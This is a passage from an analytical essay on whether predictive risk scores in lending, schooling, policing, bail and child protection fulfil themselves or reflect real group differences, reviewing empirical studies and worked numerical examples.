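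If a lender uses a cutoff, researchers can estimate the effect of its response to a forecast without randomizing. Suppose the lender adds a surcharge when the forecast exceeds 40%. Borrowers at 39.9% and 40.1% are almost identical, except that only the latter pay the surcharge. Any jump in defaults at the cutoff is therefore the effect of the surcharge, provided that everything else changes smoothly there. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Extending the result to borrowers far from the cutoff requires assuming that the surcharge adds the same risk for everyone. That assumption matters if most of a disadvantaged group scores 70%.

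Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors also consider a less familiar case, in which the prediction rule is more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose the direct effect of debt on default is linear, but the lender's forecast also depends on the square of the debt ratio. The forecast must then cause any curve in the default rate. This seems the most fragile of their conditions, because the researcher has to know that the direct effect is linear. If it is curved, the researcher will mistake part of it for feedback.

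They tested all three approaches on census data with simulated feedback. When one of the conditions held, an ordinary learning algorithm that took the old prediction as an input could forecast outcomes under a new model. When none held, adding the old prediction made the forecasts worse. To use the method in a real case, someone has to check that one of the conditions holds, and the institution must have kept a record of its predictions.

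The proofs assume that a prediction changes people's outcomes but not their characteristics, and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. Police patrols can break the second assumption, because an officer sent to one street is unavailable for another.

### From an effect to a gap

A prediction can change everyone's outcomes and leave the gap between groups where it was. Let *s* be the share of a group that receives some treatment because of a prediction, and *e* the treatment's average effect on those people. The prediction then adds

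*s*_A × *e*_A − *s*_B × *e*_B

to the gap between groups A and B. If a surcharge raises the risk of default by 10 points for anyone who pays it, and 50% of A and 20% of B pay it, the surcharge adds 5 points to A's default rate and 2 to B's, so it widens the gap by 3. If 30% of each group pay it, both rates rise by 3 points and the gap stays the same. Many studies estimate *e* for everyone together, which isn't enough.

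### Cashiers and their managers

The clearest evidence that predictions can feed back into a group gap comes from the workplace. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 shops of a French grocery chain over 4,371 working days. About 28% had North African or Sub-Saharan African names. A computer set the cashiers' schedules without their input, so each cashier worked under different managers on different days more or less by chance.

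The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair North African names with words such as "incompetent". Glover and co-authors then compared how minority cashiers' work and other cashiers' work changed on days with more biased managers.

| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers of a manager one standard deviation more biased |
| --- | --- | --- |
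| Absent | 1.6% of days | +1.0 percentage point |
| Minutes worked beyond schedule | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | +1.2 |

These are effects on the cashiers' behaviour, because the figures came from time clocks and tills, not from managers' opinions. Glover and colleagues think the best explanation is that biased managers had less to do with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. In a later survey, minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember biased managers. Hostility doesn't seem to have been the cause, since minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them, and said that these managers gave them cleaning duties less often.

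Over all days, minority cashiers served about as many customers as the others, but on days with unbiased managers, they served 9% more. Glover and colleagues infer that the company had set a higher bar for minority applicants, perhaps because bias lowered their performance once they were hired. Someone looking only at the averages would have concluded that the two groups were equally good and that nothing was wrong. The company would not have noticed the problem from its managers' results either, because biased managers' teams did no worse overall.

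The 9% comes from only about a tenth of the days, because few managers were unbiased. Minority cashiers may also have saved their effort for those days, in which case bias would not have lowered their average. But people's scores on this kind of test vary considerably between sittings, which probably makes the estimated effects too small. The study varied the manager's attitude, not a forecast, so it is evidence about what low expectations can do at work rather than about hiring software.

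### Pupils and their teachers

Rosenthal and Jacobson's experiment, in which teachers were told that randomly chosen pupils were about to bloom, is much more famous but gives weaker support. *Pygmalion in the Classroom* reports that the 65 chosen children gained 12.2 IQ points and the 255 others gained 8.4. Nearly all of this advantage came from 19 children in the first two grades. The advantage was 15.4 points in the first grade, where seven children were chosen, and close to zero from the third grade up.

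Children from Mexican families gained more from high expectations than other children did, but the difference was not statistically significant. If it were real, raising teachers' expectations of everyone would have narrowed the gap between the groups. The experiment could not show what low expectations do, because the researchers only raised teachers' expectations.

The result has not replicated well. Rosenthal and Jacobson report in a footnote that a repeat in two middle-class Midwestern schools found no effect on total IQ. Boys in those schools gained in reasoning from high expectations and girls lost, the reverse of the original result. Claiborn (1969) retested pupils after two months and found no relative gains. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021), only slightly more than a third of the replications showed an effect.

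Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of this research in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. They concluded that teachers' expectations do have self-fulfilling effects, but that these are typically small and may fade rather than build up from year to year. They also think teachers' expectations may predict results mainly because they are accurate. Jussim's later chapter *Teacher Expectations* calls the effects "weak, fragile, and fleeting". This favours the second position, that feedback has only a small effect.

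Jussim and Harber allow one important exception, which is that effects may be strong among pupils from stigmatised groups. A small average effect could then conceal a larger effect on the gap between groups. If low expectations lowered the test scores of pupils in a minority of 10% by five points and did not affect anyone else, the average score would fall by half a point, but the gap would widen by five points.

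### Warnings that schools and agencies act on

Software now makes some of these predictions, usually in the hope that someone will prevent the predicted outcome. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a dropout risk score for every pupil in the sixth to ninth grades, using more than 40 characteristics. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated nearly a decade of these scores by comparing pupils just on either side of the cutoffs between risk categories. A higher risk label may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they could not rule out no effect.

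It would be hard to say why. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. The schools may have ignored the warnings or acted on them without success. In the version published in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues argue that individual scores may add little where inequality drives the outcome, even if the scores are accurate and effective help is available. Knowing which schools and districts pupils attend could be enough to direct the help.

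Other warning systems have had more effect. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence, from Ann-Marie Faria and colleagues, that they can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Such an experiment measures the combined effect of the warning and the school's response to it.

A field experiment at the Dutch benefits agency UWV shows that an accurate prediction can have almost no effect when it leads only to a weak action, such as an email. The agency predicted which claimants would be paid too much and have to return money, and emailed 6,747 of them. About 4,000 opened the message. *What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?* (2019) reports that 3.8% of claimants had to repay when the agency used the system and 4.0% when it did not, which is not a significant difference.

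### People who see their own scores

A score can also affect people directly if they learn it. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this in an online game in which all 566 participants played borrowers. An investor could keep 10 units of money or hand them over, in which case the borrower received 30 units and could return any amount or none. Before deciding, some borrowers learned that an algorithm had predicted whether they would return more than 10.

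Borrowers returned 12.2 units on average when they saw no prediction, 13.5 when they learned that the investor had seen a favourable prediction, and 9.1 when they learned that the investor had invested despite seeing an unfavourable one.

The effect came from predictions that were wrong about the person. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to judge who was inclined to repay. Borrowers who were inclined to repay returned 13.7 units without a prediction and 9.5 after an unfavourable one. Among borrowers who were not, a favourable prediction raised repayments from 9.4 to 12.5 units. Correct predictions made no significant difference. The algorithm's accuracy was 19% higher when borrowers saw its predictions, because some of them changed their behaviour to match its wrong predictions.

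When borrowers learned their score but knew that the investor had not seen it, an unfavourable prediction had a smaller effect, and they repaid 10.5 units on average. Bauer and Gill suggest that the score works as an anchor for what people think others expect of them. A bad score also gives borrowers an excuse to return less if the investor has seen it and invested anyway. Borrowers didn't use this excuse when the bad prediction came from human experts, and returned 12.0 units.

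These effects on behavior are large, but the setting was artificial. Each unit was worth ten cents, the game lasted one round, and borrowers said what they would do under each prediction before learning which one applied to them. The survey question was also imprecise, correctly classifying only 63% of the borrowers who saw no prediction.

Bauer and Gill's main results don't compare social groups, but the effect they found would create a gap in how much two groups return if an algorithm made more mistakes about one of them. Suppose it wrongly gave a bad score to 30% of the reliable borrowers in group A and 10% of those in group B. Reliable borrowers in A would then return about 0.8 units less on average than those in B, even though both groups began with the same inclinations.

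### Patrols and arrests

In a randomised trial between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department gave officers daily maps with twenty small boxes to patrol when they had time. Each day was randomly assigned to use boxes picked by either an algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compares the arrests on the two kinds of day. The shares below are of all arrests of Black, Latino and white people, and the figures for North Hollywood allow for its smaller number of algorithm days.

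| Division | Black and Latino share of arrests, analyst's map | Black and Latino share of arrests, algorithm's map | Arrests inside the boxes, analyst's map | Arrests inside the boxes, algorithm's map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foothill | 80.4% | 80.0% | 33 | 61 |
| North Hollywood | 72.4% | 72.4% | 34 | 57 |
| Southwest | 96.1% | 97.3% | 102 | 208 |

The ethnic mix of arrests and the total number in each division barely changed. Arrests roughly doubled inside the boxes the algorithm chose, but those boxes also had two to three times as much reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill.

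This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' maps did. The trial did not test policing without predictions, because the analysts were making predictions too. It also could not have detected the runaway feedback loops that the urn model produces. The two kinds of map alternated in the same streets and drew on the same past crimes, so a loop that built up over months would have affected both.

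The algorithm also used data only on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report themselves, so its data depended less on where the police had been. The simulations of Oakland used data on drug crimes, which police mostly discover. Brantingham and colleagues accept that "pessimism may be warranted" for systems that learn from arrests or from crimes that police have more discretion to pursue. They note that arrests may not reflect changes in stops and searches.

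The algorithm's maps may have had a small effect on crime itself. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) found that reported crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', although the difference could be chance. To the extent that patrols prevent the crimes a forecast predicts, the forecast is self-defeating. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes that several of the 2015 paper's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, and that another randomised trial, in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

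### Does a higher interest rate cause default?

Lending has been the main example of a self-fulfilling prediction so far, and economists have run experiments that set interest rates at random. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, who also use the lending example, remark that regulation prevents lenders from doing this, but that isn't true everywhere.

People who accept an expensive loan may be riskier to begin with, so comparing borrowers at high and low rates would not isolate the effect of the rate, even if the offers were random. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman solved this problem in *Observing Unobservables* (2009), an experiment with a South African lender. They randomised the rate in the offer letter. After customers had accepted, a random subset got a lower rate than the letter had promised.

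Suppose that 12% of people who accept a low-rate offer default. Among those who accept a high-rate offer, 20% default if they pay the high rate and 18% default if they get a surprise discount after accepting. The discount can't have changed who accepted, so the high rate itself causes 2 percentage points of default. The other 6 points of the difference arise because riskier people accept high-rate loans. A lender who compared only the 12% and the 20% would overstate the feedback from rate to default by a factor of four.

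In the actual experiment, Karlan and Zinman found only weak evidence that the higher rate itself caused default. They found stronger evidence that customers defaulted less when they learned, again as a surprise, that repaying this loan would get them cheaper ones in future. A borrower who expects bad terms whatever happens has less reason to keep up the payments, so a lender who predicts default could bring it about even if the current rate did little harm.

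In *Targeted Debt Relief and the Origins of Financial Distress* (2020), Will Dobbie and Jae Song studied Americans who were struggling with credit card debt. Borrowers randomly chosen for larger reductions in interest and fees were more likely to finish repaying and less likely to go bankrupt. Lowering monthly payments by spreading them over a longer period did not have the same benefit. So the cost of a loan can cause default, at least among people already close to default.

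The surcharge in this example raised group A's default rate by 18 points, and neither experiment suggests that ordinary differences in interest rates have an effect nearly that large. To estimate the effect on a racial gap, one would also need to know how much more each group pays because of its scores and how strongly its members respond to paying more. A lender could learn this at its own cutoffs if it kept its old scores.

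### Does detention cause later crime?

Many courts assign cases to judges by chance, which creates an unintended experiment because some judges are much stricter than others. Suppose a strict judge detains 60 of every 100 defendants before trial and a lenient one detains 40. Later, 33 of every 100 defendants seen by the strict judge commit new offences, compared with 31 for the lenient judge. Since the two groups of defendants were alike to begin with, the two extra offenders come from the 20 whose detention depended on the judge. For those 20, detention raised the risk of a new offence by 10 percentage points.

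The method gives no information about defendants whom every judge would detain or release. It also assumes that strict judges affect later offending only by detaining defendants, and not, for example, by setting harsher conditions for those they release.

Studies of pre-trial detention in America mostly point to some harm. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite several to support their argument that risk scores could be self-fulfilling. Arpit Gupta, Christopher Hansman and Ethan Frenchman, in *The Heavy Costs of High Bail* (2016), used the assignment of judges in Pennsylvania and found that requiring money for bail increased reoffending. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang (2018) used the same method in Philadelphia and Miami and found that detention prevented crime while defendants were locked up but increased it afterwards by roughly the same amount. Whether a high score fulfils itself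 therefore depends partly on whether crimes are counted from the start of detention or from its end.

Prison sentences can also reduce reoffending. In Norway, Manudeep Bhuller and colleagues (2020) found that defendants whom stricter judges sent to prison reoffended less, especially if they had not been working before. Norwegian prisons put a lot of effort into training prisoners and finding them work. So if a high score led to prison there, it might make the predicted reoffending less likely.

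Most of these studies vary the judge rather than the score, and a score has an effect only to the extent that it changes what the judge does. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen report that judges say they use scores more to give low-risk defendants milder sentences than to give high-risk defendants harsher ones. Suppose a high score raises the chance of detention by 10 percentage points, and detention raises the risk of reoffending by 10 percentage points. The high score then raises the risk of reoffending by one percentage point. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B get high scores, the scores widen the gap in reoffending by 0.3 percentage points.

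That is a serious matter for the people who go to prison because of a score, but it would explain very little of a gap of 10 or 20 points. The calculation leaves out prison's effects on families, neighbourhoods and the next generation of defendants. It also treats reoffending as conduct, whereas researchers usually count new arrests or charges. If the police watch people who have been to prison more closely, part of the measured effect is only a change in their records.

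### What a short trial can miss

Most of these experiments changed one manager, lender or map for a short time and left everything else alone, so they detect some kinds of feedback better than others. In Coate and Loury's model of the labour market, the whole gap between the groups was self-fulfilling, yet when one employer in a hundred changed its policy, the share of workers who trained rose by only half a percentage point. A randomised trial at that employer would find almost no feedback, which would be true of that employer but not of the market as a whole.

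To detect slower and wider feedback, a trial would have to randomise whole towns or police districts and keep the assignments unchanged for years. For example, an algorithm could direct patrols in ten districts and retrain only on the crimes recorded there, while police in ten others spread patrols according to a fixed plan. None of the policing trials described here kept the two systems apart in this way long enough for a feedback loop to develop. The researchers would also need to survey residents about crime in all twenty districts, because police records alone could show that the algorithm had increased recorded crime but not whether people had committed more crime.

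## Which group differences remain when measured independently of the prediction?

Defenders of the second position think much of the difference between groups would remain without feedback. They usually start from official records, such as police records, so they also need other evidence that those records reflect what people did.

### Prediction as a mirror

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2018) compares prediction to a mirror, arguing that all prediction assumes history will repeat itself unless someone intervenes. If something has happened more often in one group, any competent predictor, human or machine, will predict it more often for that group. Redesigning an algorithm can replace one disparity with another but can't remove them all.

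Most risk tools in American courts predict arrests, because nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. In 2017 police made arrests for 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences. The Black arrest rate that year was at least twice the white rate for every category of crime except three involving alcohol. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high.

Mayson sees two possible sources for such gaps. Police may arrest Black people more often than white people who behave the same way, or the groups may offend at different rates. If the records are distorted, courts should correct them or stop basing predictions on them. If the records are accurate, ignoring the difference also harms people. The statistician Richard Berk adjusted juvenile data so that a tool predicted violent rearrests equally often for Black and white juveniles. The tool then missed 98% of violent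 rearrests among Black juveniles and 92% among white juveniles. Most violent crime occurs within racial groups, so Mayson expects the missed crimes to fall more heavily on Black victims.

Mayson takes no position on which explanation fits the figures for violent crime. But she insists that a real difference in offending would reflect social and economic divisions, not an innate propensity, and that courts should respond to risk with support rather than restraint where they can.

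The mirror comparison works well for a disparity that is independent of the prediction. It works less well when people act on the prediction, because the prediction then helps change what happens next. If prison makes people more likely to reoffend, and courts use risk scores that lead them to imprison more of one group, the resulting difference in offending is real and accurate records will include it. Both self-fulfilled and independent disparities would therefore pass Mayson's test for sound data. An independent disparity can also become partly self-fulfilled over time. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, observes that sorting people accurately will reproduce an existing pattern of inequality in ways that more random sorting would not, and may sustain or worsen it. For example, a bank's score may contribute to a savings gap that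 it did not originally cause, if the bank uses the score to refuse mortgages for twenty years.

### Base rates and profiling

The philosopher Neven Sesardić makes the charge much more bluntly than Gendler or Mayson. He argues in *Is Racial Profiling a Legitimate Strategy in the Fight against Violent Crime?* (2018) that police who ignore group differences in violent crime commit the base-rate fallacy. He starts from murder arrests in Chicago and New York, where he puts the Black rate at about 15 times the white rate. He then supposes that 30% of murderers have some suspicious trait, compared with 0.03% of everyone else.

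| Sesardić's hypothetical figures | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Murderers | 150 | 10 |
| Murderers with the trait | 45 | 3 |
| Other people with the trait | 30 | 30 |
| Chance that someone with the trait is a murderer | 60% | 9% |

If officers draw their guns whenever the danger exceeds 50%, they will draw on all 75 Black people with the trait, 30 of whom are innocent, and on no white person who shows only that trait. Sesardić regards this as equal treatment because the same threshold applies to everyone. He asks why Black citizens who would accept the threshold in an all-Black country should reject it in a mixed one. One answer is that everyone in an all-Black country would share the risk of a mistaken confrontation, whereas in a mixed country most voters can set a threshold whose mistakes fall on other people. Sesardić would reply that Black people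 also gain most from the policy, because they are the main victims of the crimes it is meant to prevent.

The calculation is correct, but it depends on two assumptions. Sesardić assumes that arrests roughly track offending, which he calls reasonable but says he can't defend in detail in the article. He also assumes that the trait is equally common among innocent people in both groups. This second assumption fails in Mayson's example from New Orleans. Police there arrested Black men so often for trivial things that she could infer almost nothing from a Black client's three past arrests, whereas three arrests were a bad sign for a white client. If Sesardić's trait were five times as common among innocent Black people, 150 of them would have it, and the chance that a Black person with the trait was a murderer would fall from 60% to 23%. If it were fifteen times as common, the chance would be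 9%, the same as for white people.

Mayson reports that several developers of risk tools found past misdemeanour convictions less predictive for people of colour, and that Pennsylvania's sentencing commission dropped past arrests from its tool because their meaning varied so much by race. Dropping them made the tool less accurate. She would prefer to let an algorithm consider race when weighing a defendant's record, which in these cases would lower Black defendants' scores and improve accuracy. A colour-blind rule, by contrast, would ignore the fact that the same record can differ in predictive value between racial groups.

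Frederick Schauer suggests banning police from using race because they would give it too much weight. Sesardić would rather train them, and he cites research that stereotypes are usually no more extreme than the real differences. Philip Kitcher objects to profiling people without trying to change the conditions behind the statistics. Sesardić replies that police have to act here and now, and that explaining crime is a job for criminologists. That is a good answer for an officer facing someone who may be armed, but a poor one for a police chief choosing a policy for the next ten years, because that choice may affect those conditions.

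Sesardić also considers a case of feedback in which profiling cuts crime by 20%, but the resentment it causes then raises crime by 40%, leaving it 12% higher than at the start. He doubts that this would happen. If it did, he would try to correct the mistaken belief that police act out of hostility rather than give up a policy he considers beneficial in itself. But the 30 innocent people in his example could resent having a gun drawn on them even if they understood the officer's motives. Until the resentment faded, crime would be higher than before by his own figures, which is a reason against the policy.

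### Surveys compared with arrests

Researchers can test Sesardić's assumption that arrests track offending by measuring behaviour in a way that doesn't depend on the police. This can reveal a disparity that comes only from how offences are recorded. But it can't distinguish a disparity that the prediction caused from one that would have existed anyway, because both consist of things people really did. To tell them apart, researchers also have to see what happens when the prediction changes.

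The apparent racial difference in drug use is the clearest case of an artifact. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, according to the surveys Mayson cites, but police arrest Black people for it far more often. Some studies of college students find that white and Hispanic students use illegal drugs more than Black and Asian students do. The Oakland police records described earlier similarly exaggerated the difference in drug use between two areas. Mayson also cites research by David Huizinga and colleagues, who followed young people in three cities and found large racial differences in police contact even among those who reported similar offending.

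Surveys have their own distortions. If 10% of each of two groups use a drug, but 90% of users in one group admit it and only 70% in the other, the survey will show 9% and 7%. Surveys of college students leave out people who aren't in college, and household surveys miss people in prison or without a home. Questions about drug use also don't measure dealing, which police tend to pursue more than use.

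Few people would admit to a robbery in a survey, so researchers studying violent crime ask the victims. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics surveys households about crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported, and asks what the offender looked like. Mayson's statement that most violent crime occurs within racial groups rests on the bureau's figures for 2012 to 2015. Researchers can also use this kind of data to check arrest figures. Suppose victims say that 30% of robbers belonged to some group. If that group also makes up 30% of people arrested for robbery, arrests probably reflect who commits robberies. If it makes up 45%, either the police are pursuing its members harder or its robbers are easier to catch.

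Victims can misjudge a stranger's race, especially in the dark, and may guess according to their expectations. Their reports also describe incidents rather than individual offenders, so ten robberies by one man produce ten descriptions of a robber, which can make offending look more common in his group than it is.

### Death records and homicide

Victim surveys can't cover homicide, but few killings go unrecorded, and a doctor or coroner certifies the death whether or not the police find the killer. Sesardić quotes Department of Justice figures for 1980 to 2008 that put the rate of homicide offenders at 34.4 per 100,000 Black people and 4.5 per 100,000 white people, a ratio of 7.6. These rates depend partly on whom the police identify. Death records offer a check because they show how many members of each group were killed.

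To estimate offending from victim counts, we need to know how often people kill within their own group. In an invented example, two groups have 100,000 members each, with 30 victims in one and 5 in the other, and 90% of victims in each group are killed by someone from the same group. Members of the first group then commit 27 of the 30 killings in their own group and an average of 0.5 in the other, or 27.5 in total. Members of the second group commit 7.5. A six-to-one ratio of victims therefore implies a ratio of offenders of less than four to one, which is still large.

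Mayson cites a comparison by Corinne Riddell and colleagues of homicide rates among Black and white men in each state. The racial difference in gun homicide is large nationally but varies from state to state. Policing records alone can't explain a difference in deaths. The variation between states suggests that the gap depends on local conditions, though it doesn't show which ones.

Death certificates can misstate a person's race or the cause of death, but the bigger danger is in what people infer from them. A gap in homicide doesn't establish a similar gap in burglary or drug dealing, and even at the higher of the two rates the Justice Department reported, there was only about one offender a year for every 2,900 people. Some of the deaths, though real, may also result from feedback. If police expect no help from witnesses in a neighbourhood and put little effort into solving murders there,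 residents may kill in revenge.

### Random checks

Tax offices and benefits agencies can measure base rates more directly by checking people at random. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, shows why random checks matter. It pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and inspectors check that they do. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, describe the profile DUO used from 2012 to 2023 to help decide whom to check. It gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, attended vocational courses or lived near their parents. The profile didn't mention ethnicity, but it singled out students with a non-European migration background disproportionately often. DUO scored more than 350,000 students before anyone noticed this disparity. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

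The first evidence of bias came from students' surnames. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that official statistics on migration background later showed an even larger disparity. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* adds that 98% of the court cases over grants that DUO wanted back involved students with a migration background.

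None of these figures measures how often each group misused the grant. The 98% depends on where the inspectors looked. Holstege and colleagues judge the profile by whether it labels each group "high risk" equally often, which is a reasonable first test for indirect discrimination but takes no account of who broke the rules. If inspectors visit 2,000 students in one group and 200 in another, and find violations by 4% of each, they record 80 violations in the first group and 8 in the second. Even the 4% could be wrong for each group as a whole, because the profile may have led inspectors to unusual members of both.

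The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, suspended the profile and ordered checks on a random sample only, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*. In a random sample, each group's violation rate estimates its base rate, with no need to correct for who was selected. The sample has to be large when violations are rare. If 1,000 random checks in each group turn up 40 violations in one and 20 in the other, the estimated gap is 2 percentage points, but the true gap could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5. An agency can keep its profile and still set aside some checks for a random sample.

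Inspectors can still reach wrong verdicts when students are selected at random. Students won a quarter of their court cases against DUO. Suppose that 2% of students in each of two groups break the rules, and that inspectors wrongly accuse 1% of the honest students in one group and 3% in the other. A random audit would then show violation rates of about 3% and 5%. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that statistical disparities are often symptoms of deeper faults in an institution, and that many harms from automated decisions occur because people have no proper way to appeal. Proper appeals at DUO would have improved the data as well as the treatment of students.

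### Judges who release almost everyone

The chance assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges, which the detention studies relied on, can also help to measure base rates. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, use this to estimate what defendants in jail would have done if a judge had released them, which is the selective labels problem in its purest form. They study 595,186 cases before 268 judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013. "Misconduct" means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. The method has four steps:

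1. **Work out what the records allow.** Of every 1,000 white defendants, judges released 767, and 204 of those went on to misconduct. If none of the 233 detained defendants would have done so, the group's risk was 20.4%. If all of them would have, it was 43.7%. For Black defendants, the same reasoning gives a range of 23.1% to 53.6%. The ranges overlap so much that the records alone don't reveal which group was riskier.
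2. **Look for lenient judges.** Defendants who come before different judges in the same court at the same time are alike on average. A judge who released everyone would therefore reveal the true risk of each group.
3. **Extrapolate.** No such judge exists, but some come close. Suppose misconduct occurs among 30% of the people released by judges who free 70% of defendants, 33% for judges who free 80%, and 36% for judges who free 90%. Extending the line gives 39% for a judge who freed everyone. With the real data, Arnold and colleagues put the risk at 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.
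4. **Compare people with the same potential for misconduct.** The estimated risks make it possible to calculate how often judges released those who would have gone on to misconduct and those who would not.

| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released | 767 | 695 |
| Released, followed by misconduct | 204 | 231 |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 346 | 436 |
| Share of these whom judges released | 59% | 53% |
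| Share of all others whom judges released | 86% | 82% |

The last two rows follow from the first three. After allowing for differences between courts and times, Arnold and colleagues find a gap in release rates of 6.8 percentage points. They attribute 4.2 points of it to judges treating equally risky people differently, and the other 2.6 to the difference in risk. A 9-point difference in risk remains even after they correct for whom the judges chose to release, which gives the second position some support. But that difference explains less than half of the gap in release rates.

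Arnold and colleagues call the 4.2 points "unwarranted", a term that could mislead. Their measure averages two differences in error rates, and the impossibility result implies that if base rates differ, even an unprejudiced judge with a calibrated score will usually have unequal error rates, like the lender in the earlier example. Arnold and colleagues find that some of the disparity in New York comes from racial bias and some from judges responding to real differences in average risk when they can't tell individuals apart.

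The estimate of risk depends on how one extends the line. A straight line gives 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for Black defendants, a gap of 6 points instead of 9. The finding of discrimination is less sensitive to this choice, since it would disappear only if Black defendants' risk were as high as 51.6%. The method also assumes that a judge affects misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. And if police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants, the figures overstate their risk and understate discrimination. The researchers found a similar level of discrimination when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on the police.

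They also say that the difference in risk need not be innate. It could come from heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, or from discrimination in housing and jobs. The 9-point difference therefore doesn't depend on whom these judges released, but it may depend on policing and on discrimination elsewhere.

### Screeners and investigators in child protection

The same method can also reverse the apparent direction of a difference. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) studies Michigan's hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A screener decides whether each call deserves an investigation, and an investigator then decides whether to recommend foster care. The system assigns screeners and investigators more or less by chance. Of the calls about Black children, 2.6% ended in foster care, compared with 1.7% of those about white children. Taken alone,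 these rates could suggest that the Black children were in more danger at home.

Baron and colleagues measure danger by whether a child left at home would face a new investigation within six months. This outcome is missing only for the roughly 2% of children who went into foster care, so the possible range of risk is much narrower than for bail. It runs from 12.5% to 15.1% for Black children and from 13.7% to 15.4% for white children. Among screeners whose calls led to foster care at most 1% of the time, the ranges narrow to 12.7–13.7% and 13.8–14.8% and no longer overlap. Extrapolating to a screener whose calls never led to foster care gives 12.9% for Black children and 14.1% for white children.

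Black children, whom the agency removed more often, were on average at slightly lower risk. A call about a Black child was 55% more likely to end in foster care than a call about a white child with the same risk. The gap was largest among children who would have faced another investigation if left at home. The agency placed 8.5% of the Black children in this group in foster care, and 4.5% of the white children. Earlier research in Michigan found that children at such risk did better in foster care, so Baron and colleagues suggest that the agency may be failing white children by leaving them in dangerous homes. A norm of equal treatment would hardly require anyone to deny a base rate here, because Black children had the slightly lower base rate of risk.

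A new investigation is an imperfect sign of harm, since it happens only if somebody reports the family again. If people report Black families more readily, the estimate for Black children is too high and the true difference is larger. The estimates also cover only children who were the subject of a call. By age 18, 53% of Black children in the United States have been through an investigation, compared with 28% of white children. If callers report Black families on weaker grounds, a larger share of the calls about Black children will concern safe homes, which lowers the average risk among those children. A companion paper, *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (2024), develops ways to allow for such earlier discrimination and for errors in how agencies record race.

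One institution's decisions can also create the base rates that another takes as given. The gap in risk between Black and white children was 1.2 points among all calls but 2 points among the cases that reached investigators (15.5% for Black children and 17.5% for white children), though the comparison is rough because the two samples cover different years. Screeners forwarded calls about Black children more readily than equally risky calls about white children, which would widen the gap. The whole 2-point gap is independent of an investigator's prediction, even if screeners' earlier decisions produced part of it.

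### Dividing up one gap

In an invented example, a city uses a score based on past arrests to decide whom the police watch and whom the courts detain. Each year the police arrest 9% of group C and 3% of group D. In a reliable anonymous survey, 20% of C and 15% of D say they committed an offence. As a trial, the city then stops using the score in some randomly chosen districts and repeats the survey there.

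| | Group C | Group D | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrest rate with the score | 9% | 3% | 6 points |
| Offending with the score | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Share of offenders arrested | 45% | 20% | |
| Offending without the score | 18% | 15% | 3 points |

C's arrest rate is three times D's, but its rate of offending is only a third higher, even though the two gaps are similar in percentage points. This is because the police catch 45% of offenders in C and 20% in D. If they caught 20% in both groups, they would arrest 4% of C and 3% of D, and five points of the six-point gap in arrests would disappear. If they caught 45% in both, they would arrest 9% of C and 6.75% of D, and 3.75 points would disappear. So the size of the recording artifact depends on which level of policing one takes as normal, but at either level it is more than half of the gap in arrests.

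In the trial, offending in C falls from 20% to 18%, and in D it doesn't change. Two points of the five-point gap are therefore self-fulfilled, and three are independent of the score. Both before and after the trial, a critic would be right to say that C offends more, but wrong to say, based on the arrest figures, that it offends three times as much.

The survey is essential in the trial too. If the police in the districts without the score caught only 30% of C's offenders, arrests there would fall from 9% to 5.4%. Anyone relying on arrests would think offending had dropped by 40%, when it had dropped by 10%. The trial would also need about 6,000 people from group C in each arm to reliably detect a fall in offending from 20% to 18%, and more if researchers randomised whole districts.

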